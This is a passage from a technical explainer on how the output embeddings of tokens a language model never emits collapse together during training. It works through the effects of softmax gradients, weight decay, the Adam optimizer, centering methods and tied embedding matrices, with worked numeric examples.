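This bound follows from Lazić and colleagues' equations, although their lemma does not use it. It shows that $r^2p < \lambda$ is sufficient for shrinking but not necessary. The learning-rate condition that replaces it is much easier to meet. With 1,024 entries and their peak learning rate of 0.0001, $\eta r^2p$ would be only about 0.1 even if $p$ were 1. Under plain gradient descent with these settings, the distance would never grow, however badly the model fitted the data.

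The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how the bounds differ. The hidden states are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the unembeddings start at a = (0, 0.4) and b = (0, −0.4). Suppose the softmax denominator is 10 in both contexts, the learning rate is 1, and there is no weight decay.

| Hidden state | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.122 | 0.082 |
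| (1, −0.5) | 0.082 | 0.122 |

Averaged over the two contexts, the first step moves a by (−0.102, −0.010) and b by (−0.102, +0.010). Both move left by the same amount, the shared push, and slightly towards each other, so the distance between them falls from 0.8 to 0.78. In the recursion, $q_n$ is 0.101 in both contexts, and $M$ has the factors 0.101 horizontally and 0.025 vertically, so the vertical difference shrinks by 2.5%. In the published bound, $r^2$ is 1.25 and $p$ is 0.122, which gives a factor of 1.15 and would allow the distance to grow to 0.92.

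### Shrinking without weight decay

Continuing the example with both denominators held at 10 gives approximately the following values.

| Steps | Shared move to the left | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 1,500 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.999 |
| 220,000 | 10 | 0.066 | 0.99998 |

The previous section treated the pushes on a and b as equal, so the distance between a and b stayed at 0.8. With the exact pushes, the distance shrinks, but more and more slowly, because $M$ is proportional to the tokens' probabilities, which fall as the tokens move away. In the long run, taking ten times as many steps reduces the distance by only 44%.

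In real training the shrinking can stop much earlier. The total amount of shrinking depends on the sum of the unused tokens' probabilities over all steps. In the example, the probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$, so the sum grows without limit. If the ordinary tokens' logits also rise, the unused tokens' probabilities can fall fast enough that the sum stays finite, and part of the difference then remains however long training lasts.

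The effect is also spread over many directions. The factors $\mu$ of $M$ add up to the average of $q_n|h_n|^2$, so if the hidden states have $d$ entries and a squared length of $d$, the average factor is about equal to the tokens' probability. The published bound uses $r^2p$, which is $d$ times larger, because it covers the case where all hidden states lie along a single line. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a constant probability of 0.0000003 (the upper end of the average reported for padding rows), a million steps would shrink a difference in an average direction by about 0.03%.

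Differences shrink faster along the common component of the hidden states, where the same small probability multiplies a much larger squared length. They do not shrink at all along a direction at right angles to every hidden state. If a and b had a third coordinate, 0.3 for one and −0.3 for the other, and both hidden states had 0 there, the gap of 0.6 would never change. Layer normalisation without a bias creates such a direction, because the plane that contains all the hidden states then passes through the origin. A difference at right angles to that plane has no effect on the logits in any training context, so gradient descent does not remove it.

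### What weight decay adds

Weight decay removes the same fraction of $\Delta$ in every direction, whatever the hidden states and probabilities are. By the tighter bound, the distance at the end of training is at most about $e^{-S}$ times the initial distance, where $S$ is the sum of $\eta\lambda$ over all steps. If $\eta\lambda$ stays constant, the distance at least halves every $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

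In untied models, the input embeddings of absent tokens receive no gradient, so only weight decay changes them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the formula in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, using small Mamba models, an alternative to transformers, with 500 tokens absent from the training data. They trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate shrinking step, with a learning rate of 0.003 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1. After 3,000 steps, all 500 input embeddings had shrunk to about 41% of their initial length, as $(1-\eta\lambda)^{3000}$ predicts.

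The same arithmetic fits OLMoE, an open model trained for about 1.2 million steps. Liu and colleagues found 251 input embeddings close to zero in this model. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Of their embeddings, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, while the embeddings of all tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. The reduction corresponds to an $S$ of about 26.3, which is within the range of 26 to 27 calculated from the published training schedule.

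The softmax keeps pushing the unembeddings of never-emitted tokens, so they do not vanish. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input embeddings from many models, and 92% of them had unembeddings at least 0.3 times the median length in their vocabulary. Weight decay removes part of each unembedding at every step. The softmax's push is shared across never-emitted tokens, so it replaces only the part they have in common. Each token's individual part comes from its random starting vector, and nothing restores it once decay has removed it.

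Weight decay by itself changes no angles, since it multiplies all vectors by the same factor, but it contributes to collapse in direction when combined with the push. If the individual part starts with length $r_0$ and the common part has length $s$ late in training, the cosine similarity is then about $s^2/(s^2 + r_0^2e^{-2S})$. With the push alone, the cosine can approach 1 only through the slow growth of $s$, whereas decay shrinks the individual part exponentially.

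The accumulated decay $S$ varies widely between training runs. Under gradient descent, an $S$ of 26 would make never-emitted unembeddings equal to about eleven decimal places. Lazić and colleagues trained their logic models for 50,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of at most 0.0001. If the decay is multiplied by the learning rate, as in the lemma, $S$ is at most 0.005 and weight decay shrinks the differences by at most 0.5%. In that case, almost all of the collapse in those runs must have another cause.

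Developers also choose which matrices to decay. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) describes the settings of OLMo 2, which exempt the input embeddings from weight decay but apply it to the unembeddings with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. At the peak learning rate of the 1-billion-parameter model, decay alone would shrink a vector by a factor of $e$ in 25,000 steps, and the run lasted 1.9 million steps. In such a model, weight decay acts strongly on the unembeddings of never-emitted tokens.

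Stronger weight decay has the opposite effect on ordinary tokens, making the directions of their unembeddings less similar. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity among all unembeddings fell steadily as weight decay increased. This is probably because decay removes any drift that the whole vocabulary shares, while the loss maintains useful differences between ordinary tokens, which never-emitted tokens lack.

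### Why the minimum has only one vector for all of them

The recursion describes single steps. A symmetry argument identifies where they lead when the hidden states stay fixed.

The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the output weights, which means that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. *Multinomial Logistic Regression*, a set of mathematical notes, proves this from the matrix of second derivatives. At a single position this matrix is

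$$\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)\otimes hh^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the vector of all token probabilities and $\otimes$ combines the two matrices by multiplying every entry of the first by the whole of the second. Neither factor has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss never curves downwards.

Convexity alone does not guarantee a single minimum, because adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the loss unchanged. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) rules out such shifts by considering only matrices whose rows add up to zero, and gives conditions under which the loss is strictly convex on those matrices. The loss may also have no minimum. *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers* (2020) explains that a sufficiently expressive classifier can keep lowering the cross-entropy by making its outputs larger.

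Weight decay solves both problems. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k|u_k|^2$ curves upwards in every direction and grows without limit, so for any positive $\lambda$ the total loss is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Softmax and robust regressions* make the same point about regularised softmax classifiers.

Now exchange the unembeddings of two never-emitted tokens at this minimum. The total loss stays the same, because neither token is ever a target and the penalty treats all tokens alike. The exchanged weights are therefore also a minimum, and as there is only one, the two unembeddings must be equal. Setting the gradient to zero gives their common value:

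$$\lambda u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n\,h_n$$

where $p_n$ is the probability of one such token in context $n$. The vector points away from the average hidden state, with each context weighted by the token's probability there. Contexts in which the token is least improbable therefore count most, much as they do for the max-margin direction.

In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.001$, the common vector is about (−3.39, 0), which gives each token a probability of 0.0034 in both contexts. Near this point, decay removes 0.1% of the remaining distance at each step and the softmax term removes another 0.085%, so the distance halves about every 375 steps.

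The softmax term thus remains important even at the end. The equation for the minimum implies that $\lambda|u|$ is at most $rp$, and multiplying by $r$ gives

$$r^2p \ge \lambda\,r|u|$$

If $r|u|$ is 1 or more, $r^2p$ is at least as large as $\lambda$, and Lemma 4.1 as published cannot establish that the distance is shrinking. The lemma's condition can hold at the minimum only if the unembedding is too short to produce a logit below −1 in any context. This can happen if the ordinary tokens have such high logits that unused tokens are improbable even with unembeddings close to the origin. In the example, the distance shrinks at every step even though $r^2p$ is 0.0042, more than four times $\lambda$.

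The cross-entropy gradients sum to zero across all tokens, so at the minimum the penalty gradients must too, which means the unembeddings average to zero. The vector that never-emitted tokens share at this minimum is therefore not a mean shift of the entire vocabulary.

### When the hidden states change too

Once training also changes the hidden states, the total loss is no longer convex and can have many minima. The collapse does not depend on convexity in the whole network, though. At any point where training comes to rest, $\Delta$ must stay the same from one step to the next, so the recursion requires

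$$(\lambda I + M)\,\Delta = 0$$

Taking the dot product with $\Delta$ gives $\lambda|\Delta|^2 + \Delta\cdot M\Delta = 0$. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. Since $\lambda$ is positive, $\Delta$ is zero and the two unembeddings are equal. This holds at every resting point, regardless of how the rest of the network produces its hidden states.

An averaging argument gives another view of the same result. Replace the unembeddings of all $K$ never-emitted tokens with their average $\bar{u}$. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, uses the following identity to split the weight-decay penalty for a group of tokens:

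$$\sum_i |u_i|^2 = K|\bar{u}|^2 + \sum_i |u_i - \bar{u}|^2$$

Averaging removes the second term. It also cannot raise the cross-entropy, because the exponential function is convex, so the sum of $e^{u_i\cdot h}$ is at least $K e^{\bar{u}\cdot h}$. Differences between the unembeddings of never-emitted tokens therefore increase the sum of their squared lengths without lowering the cross-entropy. In the example, moving a and b to their average, (0, 0), reduces the sum of their squared lengths from 0.32 to 0 and their contribution to the softmax denominator from 2.04 to 2 in both contexts.

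Ordinary tokens are different because the context determines which of them is right. In a model that treats each hidden state as a free parameter with its own weight decay, Abrahao proves that the differences within a group of tokens vanish at the optimum if the tokens are equally common and the context never favours one over another. Real tokens do not meet the second condition. When Abrahao divided the vocabularies of four language models into ten broad groups, choosing the right token within a group accounted for 73% to 75% of the cross-entropy. That choice requires differences between the tokens' unembeddings. Classes with very few examples are an intermediate case, and *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) calls the merging of their output vectors "minority collapse".

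The unembeddings of never-emitted tokens collapse together under weaker weight decay than general theorems about symmetry require. Swapping two unembeddings reflects weight space in a mirror, the set of points where the two are equal. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that for any smooth loss with a mirror symmetry, sufficiently strong weight decay moves all minima onto the mirror. The decay has to be strong because the data may favour unequal solutions, which makes the loss curve downwards on either side of the mirror. Gradient descent then moves towards the mirror only if weight decay outweighs that curvature. For never-emitted tokens, the curvature across the mirror is given by $M$ and is never negative, so any positive amount of weight decay is enough.

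Two unembeddings that become exactly equal also stay equal, because every batch then gives them the same update. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this for pairs of identical hidden neurons in *Stochastic Collapse*. They also show that random variation between batches can draw training towards such states, even where the average loss would drive it away. This can happen because training repeatedly multiplies the distance to such a state by random factors. For example, if each step multiplies the distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the average distance stays the same, but one step of each kind reduces it by 1%. The unembeddings of never-emitted tokens can move closer together without this effect, because under the learning-rate condition no batch can increase the distance between them.

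When the hidden states also change during training, there is no longer a single predictable endpoint. The equation for $\lambda u$ still holds at every resting point, but its probabilities and hidden states depend on which solution training finds. Two runs that start from different random weights can therefore end with different common vectors, although all never-emitted tokens within a run share the same one.

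The recursion also assumes that a token's unembedding receives gradients only through the output layer, which is not true of input-only tokens in a tied model. And it assumes plain gradient descent, with the same learning rate for every weight. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so two never-emitted tokens with different gradients do not follow the recursion.

The table lists the contribution of each ingredient under plain gradient descent with small steps.

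| Ingredient | Collapse in direction | Collapse in distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared push | Yes, if the hidden states have a common component | No | Fast at first, then with the logarithm of the number of steps |
| Softmax curvature ($M$) | Yes, by shrinking individual parts | Only along directions that hidden states occupy | A fraction $\eta\mu$ per step, which fades with the tokens' probabilities |
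| Weight decay | Only together with the shared push | Yes, in every direction | A fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so exponential while $\eta\lambda$ is constant |

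## What the Adam optimizer changes

Developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's step by the size of that weight's past gradients. Under plain gradient descent, the push on a never-emitted token's unembedding is proportional to the probability the model gives the token, so it is weak from the start. Adam removes most of that dependence, so these unembeddings move much further and much sooner than the previous two sections suggest.

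### How Adam computes a step

For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages. The first moment $m$ averages recent gradients, and the second moment $v$ averages their squares. If $g$ is the current gradient, the updates are

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

Typical values are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.95 to 0.999 for $\beta_2$, so $m$ covers roughly the last 10 steps and $v$ the last 20 to 1,000. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Adam corrects for this at step $t$ by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$. The weight then changes by

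$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, $\hat{m}$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ equals its absolute value. The weight then moves by $\eta$ per step, whether the gradient is large or tiny. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in $\hat{m}$ but not in $\hat{v}$, and the weight moves less.

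Lemma 4.1 adds weight decay to the loss as a penalty on squared weights. This puts $\lambda w$ into the gradient, and Adam would rescale it along with the rest of the gradient. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which keeps the decay out of both moments and subtracts it directly from the weights, so it shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

### How the probability cancels

The gradient for a never-emitted token is the average of $p_n h_n$ over the positions in the batch. If the token were a thousand times less probable in every context, $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ would both be a thousand times smaller. Their ratio, and therefore the step, would stay the same as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible.

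In the toy model with hidden state (1, 2) and target "city", a learning rate of 1 gives the following first steps.

| Token | Probability | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.718 | (0.282, 0.564) | (1, 1) |
| river | 0.264 | (−0.264, −0.528) | (−1, −1) |
| A | 0.013 | (−0.013, −0.026) | (−1, −1) |
| B | 0.005 | (−0.005, −0.010) | (−1, −1) |
| Average of all four | | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

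Adam moves A and B as far as it moves "river", although "river" is 20 times as probable as A and 55 times as probable as B.

In later steps, the size of the update depends on how steady the gradient is. Where the hidden states have a strong common component, the batch average of $p_n h_n$ keeps the same sign, and Adam takes nearly full steps. Other entries fluctuate around zero from batch to batch. But all never-emitted tokens receive their gradients from the same batch, so they largely share even these irregular updates.

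In the logic models of Lazić and colleagues, Adam can move an unembedding much farther per step than gradient descent would. Each vector has 1,024 entries and the peak learning rate is 0.0001, so a full Adam step in every entry moves an unembedding by 0.0032. With the largest vocabulary, each token's initial probability is about one in ten thousand, and a gradient descent step at the same learning rate would be at most about 0.0000003 long. If an unembedding starts with a length of 1, about 310 full Adam steps in a constant direction would add a common part of the same length.

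### Where the steps become small again

The token's probability no longer cancels out of Adam's step once $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ falls to the size of $\epsilon$. For a hidden-state entry that averages about 1, this happens at a probability of around $10^{-8}$. Well below that, the denominator is practically constant, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a very large learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. The step is then proportional to the probability again.

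Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analyzes sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Kar proves that in a model with a single bias per token and no context, the logit of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however improbable the token already is. Under gradient descent it would fall by $\eta p$, where $p$ is the token's current predicted probability.

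Kar also trained small language models on artificial sequences. Half of the 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred, and the output layer was untied. After 20,000 steps, the optimizers had suppressed the unused tokens to very different degrees. (The logarithms are natural, and a uniform prediction would give −8.3.)

| Optimizer | Mean logit of the whole vocabulary | Mean log-probability of unused tokens |
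|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | −13.5 |
| AdamW, $\beta_2$ = 0.95, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | −16.04 | −20.5 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | −8.45 | −21.7 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | −46.83 | −27.4 |

Unused tokens were about a million times less probable under Adam with $\beta_2$ = 0.95 than under gradient descent.

The approximation from the section on the shared push, $1/p(t) \approx 1/p(0) + \eta|h|^2t$, gives roughly the right log-probabilities for both optimizers. The hidden states have 64 entries, so their squared length is about 64. For gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.02 with momentum of 0.9 gives an effective learning rate of 0.2, and the predicted log-probability is −12.5. For Adam in the range where $\epsilon$ dominates, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\epsilon$, which is 300,000, and the predicted log-probability is −26.7. The close agreement is partly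 luck, because the approximation treats all contexts as one.

The second moment's memory imposes another limit. Each step multiplies $v$ by at least $\beta_2$. If a token's probability falls faster than $\sqrt{v}$ can, the denominator still reflects larger past gradients, and the steps shrink. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, $\sqrt{v}$ can fall by only about 0.05% per step, so its natural logarithm can fall by only about 10 over 20,000 steps. This is probably why Adam with the longer memory suppressed Kar's unused tokens less.

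### Adam and the distance between two tokens

Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the unembeddings of two never-emitted tokens cannot move apart. Adam scales each coordinate separately, which removes that guarantee. Lazić and colleagues say that obtaining a similar result for AdamW is more involved.

In the two-dimensional example, the hidden states are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the unembeddings start at a = (0, 0.4) and b = (0, −0.4). The first gradient descent step moved both unembeddings left, and about a tenth as far towards each other. Adam makes these two movements equally large. With a learning rate of 0.01, a moves by (−0.01, −0.01) and b by (−0.01, +0.01). If steps of this size continued, a and b would meet after 40 steps, having moved only 0.4 to the left. Under gradient descent, they were still 0.62 apart after both had moved 1 to the left.

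Rotating the whole example by 45 degrees changes no logits, and gradient descent behaves exactly as before. But the hidden states become (0.35, 1.06) and (1.06, 0.35), and both entries of both gradients are positive. Adam's first step therefore moves both unembeddings by (−0.01, −0.01), and the distance between them stays at 0.8.

Adam can bring the unembeddings of never-emitted tokens together much faster than gradient descent, or it can move them in parallel, depending on how the hidden states' common component is spread across the coordinates. The unembeddings tend to take the same step in coordinates where this component is strong, so the difference between them remains. Where it is weak, small differences between their gradients can determine the direction of the step.

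### Why the average unembedding moves

Adam also moves the average unembedding of the whole vocabulary, as the last row of the toy model's table shows. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk identified Adam as a cause of the mean shift seen in language models. At every position, the output-layer gradients of all tokens sum to zero. Gradient descent multiplies them all by the same learning rate, so the steps also sum to zero and the average stays where it started. Momentum does not change this, because it only adds up past gradients. Adam divides each token's gradient by a different number, so its steps generally don't sum to zero.

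Kar gives an exact expression for the movement. In each coordinate $j$, the average unembedding changes in one step by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_i\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_{ij}}+\epsilon},\ \hat{m}_{ij}\right)$$

where the covariance runs over all tokens $i$. A token that has not recently been a target has a first moment pointing along the hidden states and a small second moment, which gives it a large multiplier. Recent targets have first moments pointing the other way and smaller multipliers. The pushes therefore outweigh the pulls, and the average moves away from the hidden states.

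To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moments during training in three GPT-2-style models and compared them with token frequencies. A straight line through the origin fitted well, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). If the second moment $v$ is proportional to frequency, Adam scales up a token's gradients 100 times as much when the token is 10,000 times rarer.

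The line cannot be exact for tokens with a frequency of zero, since it would give them a second moment of zero. Their squared gradients are small but positive, because the softmax still assigns them some probability $p$. For these tokens, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's general formula for the squared gradient reduces to the average of $p^2$ multiplied by the average squared hidden-state entry.

Kar compared 12 optimizers on a classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. Gradient descent, two forms of momentum, Shampoo, Muon and a modified Adam left the average output vector unchanged up to rounding error. Adam, RMSProp, AMSGrad, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent moved it by 0.36 to 1.4. Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the columns of an update matrix nearly perpendicular, would keep the average fixed if developers used it on the output layer, but they usually apply it only to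 the hidden layers and train the output layer with AdamW.

### Coupled Adam

The modified Adam in this comparison is Coupled Adam, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk designed to prevent the mean shift. For each coordinate, it replaces every token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same multiplier in that coordinate, so their steps sum to zero again. The rest of the network still uses ordinary Adam.

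They trained models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText, with three runs per optimizer for each combination. They also trained two larger models on SlimPajama, once with roughly the compute-optimal amount of data and once with four times as much. All the models had tied embeddings, which were exempt from weight decay.

Their measure of isotropy is the smallest value of $\sum_i e^{c\cdot u_i}$ across the tested directions $c$, divided by the largest. A value of 1 means the sum is the same in all those directions, and a strong mean shift gives a low value.

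| Parameters | Training tokens | Isotropy (Adam / Coupled) | Length of average vector | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.10 / 0.83 | 2.14 / 0.11 | 3.03 / 2.97 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.50 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.05 | 2.433 / 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 2.278 / 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.10 | 2.257 / 2.273 |
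| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 2.131 / 2.129 |

Coupled Adam greatly reduced the mean shift in every setting. It lowered the loss of the 125-million-parameter model, but it raised the loss of both larger models when they trained on the smaller amount of data and made almost no difference when they trained on four times as much. Each setting was run only once, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 could easily be chance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the tied embeddings cause the remaining shift, which had a length of up to 0.49.

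Gradient descent with momentum, used for the embeddings alone, needed a learning rate 300 to 400 times higher to do well. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it kept the average embedding vector at a length of 0.01, but the loss was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for Coupled Adam.

The output rows of never-emitted tokens can move even when the average of all rows stays fixed. These models have 50,304 output rows, 47 of which are padding. If all 47 moved by 10 in the same direction, the average would stay fixed if each of the other rows moved about 0.009 the other way. A measure that covers the whole vocabulary would barely change.

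Kar's language models show such a drift directly. Coupled Adam kept the mean logit at zero, but the unused tokens' mean log-probability still fell to −13.2, almost the same as under gradient descent. Coupled Adam removes Adam's extra amplification but leaves the ordinary shared push. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, the average second moment was about $2\times10^{-9}$, which has a square root of about 0.000045. At that value, for a token with a probability of 0.0000003 and a hidden-state entry of 1, the Coupled Adam step is about 0.7% of a full Adam step.

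### The collapse measured under AdamW

Lazić and colleagues held 100 tokens out of their logic problems. Under AdamW, the unembeddings of these tokens collapsed in direction even without weight decay ($\lambda = 0$). The researchers tried several strengths of weight decay, and higher ones made the collapse stronger. The embeddings and unembeddings were tied, but the held-out tokens never appeared in the input, so their vectors received gradients only through the output layer.

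Normalisation before the output layer also strengthened the collapse, probably because it limits the length of the hidden states. Without that limit, the model can make logits very negative by lengthening the hidden states, so the unembeddings need to move less.

Lazić and colleagues note that, in the runs with normalisation, the unembeddings of held-out tokens also have very similar lengths. But shifting all these unembeddings by the same large vector would give them similar lengths and a high cosine without changing the distances between them, so these two properties do not establish collapse in distance.

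The previous section estimated that weight decay can explain a shrinkage of at most 0.5% in these runs, assuming that the software multiplies the decay by the learning rate. The code of Lazić and colleagues builds on NanoDO, a small training library that uses the AdamW function from Optax. According to the Optax documentation, this function does multiply the decay by the learning rate. PyTorch does the same, whereas the original AdamW paper left the base learning rate out of the product.

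The estimate also used the peak learning rate for every step, although the rate rose from 0.00001 to the peak over 2,000 steps and ended at 0.00001 again. With NanoDO's default cosine schedule, the accumulated decay is about 0.00275, or less than 0.3%.

NanoDO has an option to divide $\lambda$ by the peak learning rate before passing it to Optax. Turning it on would raise the accumulated decay to about 27.5 and shrink differences nearly a trillionfold. The option is off by default, and the calculation here assumes that Lazić and colleagues left it off.

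With the default setting, Lemma 4.1 cannot explain the collapse in these runs. It guarantees at best a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, which amounts to a reduction of at most 0.5% over the whole run. Its condition, $r^2p < \lambda$, can never hold at $\lambda = 0$. Decay alone would need a $\lambda$ of about 0.25 to halve a difference in 50,000 steps with the cosine schedule.

In a related experiment, Lazić and colleagues reset all embeddings to new random values every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, then let training continue normally. In models with an added mechanism for copying input tokens, the held-out tokens ended with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. All of that similarity developed in the last 40,000 steps, when decay could remove at most 0.4% of any difference.

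The shared push, amplified by Adam, is the most likely cause of the collapse. With the largest vocabulary, plain gradient descent at the same learning rate would move a held-out unembedding by only about 0.016 over the whole run, even if the token's probability never fell below its initial value. This would raise the cosine similarity between initially orthogonal unit vectors to about 0.0003. A control run could use gradient descent with the learning rate tuned upwards, as in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's comparison, and measure both cosines and distances among the held-out tokens.

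### Output embedding centering

In January 2026, Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed correcting the mean shift without changing the optimizer. Their method, output embedding centering, has two versions. The first, $\mu$-centering, subtracts the average unembedding $\mu$ from every unembedding after each training step. The second, $\mu$-loss, adds the penalty $\lambda|\mu|^2$ to the loss to keep the average small.

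They wanted to prevent diverging logits, which can ruin expensive training runs. The average logit in any context is $\mu\cdot h$, so a large mean shift aligned with the hidden states makes all logits large in absolute value. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, but low-precision number formats round large numbers coarsely. In an example that Stollenwerk and colleagues cite, one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but if 128.5 is rounded to 128, its probability drops to 0.091.

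They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and measured how far the loss was above its best value on average. The largest untied model had an average excess of 0.412 without a countermeasure, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.061 with $\mu$-centering and 0.056 with $\mu$-loss. Soft-capping, which limits each logit with a tanh function, gave 0.073. They regard the small differences between centering and soft-capping as unreliable because divergence is partly random.

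Kar points out that in an untied model without weight decay, $\mu$-centering would not change any prediction or later gradient if arithmetic were exact. The improvement in such models must therefore come from smaller rounding errors.

Centering shifts every unembedding by the same vector, so it doesn't change the distance between two never-emitted tokens, but it can change their cosine similarity considerably. Suppose the unembeddings of two such tokens have a common part of length 3 and individual parts of length 1, at right angles to the common part and to each other. If the average unembedding across the vocabulary has length 2 in the common direction, centering shortens the common part to 1. The cosine similarity then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while the distance stays at 1.41.

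Centering usually lowers the cosines among ordinary tokens because it removes the part they all share. It can raise the cosines among never-emitted tokens if they lie closer to the origin than the rest of the vocabulary. In the same example, but with no shared part to begin with, centering would raise the cosine between the two never-emitted tokens from 0 to 0.8.

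## Tied and untied embedding matrices

The previous sections covered only the gradient through the output layer. In a tied model, a token's unembedding is also its input embedding, so a collapse at the output also changes how the token is represented at the input.

### Two gradient paths

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) derives the gradients for tied and untied models. Along the output path, every token's vector receives $(p_i - \delta_{it})\,h$ at every position. Along the input path, the gradient passes back through all the layers to the input embeddings. The total gradient that reaches the positions where token $i$ appears, averaged over the batch like the loss, is $G_i$, which is zero if the token does not appear in the batch. In an untied model, the unembedding receives only the output gradient and the input embedding receives only $G_i$.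 In a tied model, the shared vector receives the sum.

| Token | Unembedding (untied) | Input embedding (untied) | Shared vector (tied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the data | Shared push, weight decay | Weight decay only | Shared push, weight decay |
| Read but never predicted | Shared push, weight decay | Input gradients, weight decay | Shared push, input gradients, weight decay |
| Rare target | Push at most positions, a few pulls, weight decay | Input gradients in a few batches, weight decay | Push, a few pulls, a few input gradients, weight decay |

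In an untied model, an absent token's input embedding changes only if the developers apply weight decay to it. OLMo 2 exempts input embeddings from decay, so the vector keeps its random starting value, almost at right angles to all others. With decay, the distances between these vectors shrink toward zero while their cosines stay near zero, the reverse of what the shared push does to unembeddings.

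Tokens with such shrunken input embeddings can also become hard for the model to distinguish. Most transformers normalise a vector before processing it, and the usual formula adds a small constant, such as $10^{-5}$, to the vector's mean square before dividing. For an embedding a few trillionths long, like those in OLMoE, the mean square is negligible beside that constant, so normalisation doesn't restore the embedding's length and every such token enters the model as practically a zero vector.

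In a tied model, the shared push harms the input side even when it leaves the distance between two tokens unchanged. If the first layer applies RMSNorm without learned scaling, it initially normalises the two unembeddings from the earlier example, a = (0, 0.4) and b = (0, −0.4), to (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41), which are 2.83 apart. After both unembeddings move by (−10, 0), their normalised vectors are only 0.11 apart, although the ratio of the two tokens' output probabilities is unchanged.

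Lazić and colleagues accordingly expect collapse to cause the most confusion between unseen symbols when the two matrices are shared.

### Where the symmetry survives tying

If a token never appears in the data, $G_i$ is zero at every step, so the difference $\Delta$ between two such tokens follows the same recursion in tied and untied models. Swapping their vectors doesn't change any hidden state during training, so the symmetry argument also holds. The earlier conclusions about distance therefore still apply.

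Tokens that the model reads but never predicts are different. In a tied model, their recursion has an extra term:

$$\Delta(t+1) = \left[(1-\eta\lambda)I - \eta M\right]\Delta(t) - \eta\,(G_i - G_j)$$

At a resting point this gives

$$(\lambda I + M)\,\Delta = -(G_i - G_j)$$

so the two vectors stay apart if the network gains from telling them apart. A small input gradient is enough. In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 1, decay and the softmax together remove 0.185% of the vertical difference per step near the common vector. If the input gradients move a up and b down by just 0.0005 per step, the two settle about 0.54 apart.

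The exchange argument fails for the same tokens. Swapping the vectors of the start marker and the "Query" marker would make the model treat one as the other, and the loss would rise. Some input-only tokens are interchangeable in the data, such as variable names drawn at random for each problem. Swapping two of those vectors leaves the expected loss unchanged, but merging them would stop the model from distinguishing the variables. The loss can then curve downwards as the two vectors move apart from equality in either direction, as in Ziyin's general theorem, and only strong weight decay would bring them together.

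In an untied model, one can swap the unembeddings of two never-emitted tokens without moving their input embeddings, so the symmetry is exact whether or not the tokens appear in the input. Under gradient descent with weight decay, a start marker that is never a target should end up with the same unembedding as an empty padding row, even though the marker appears in every document.
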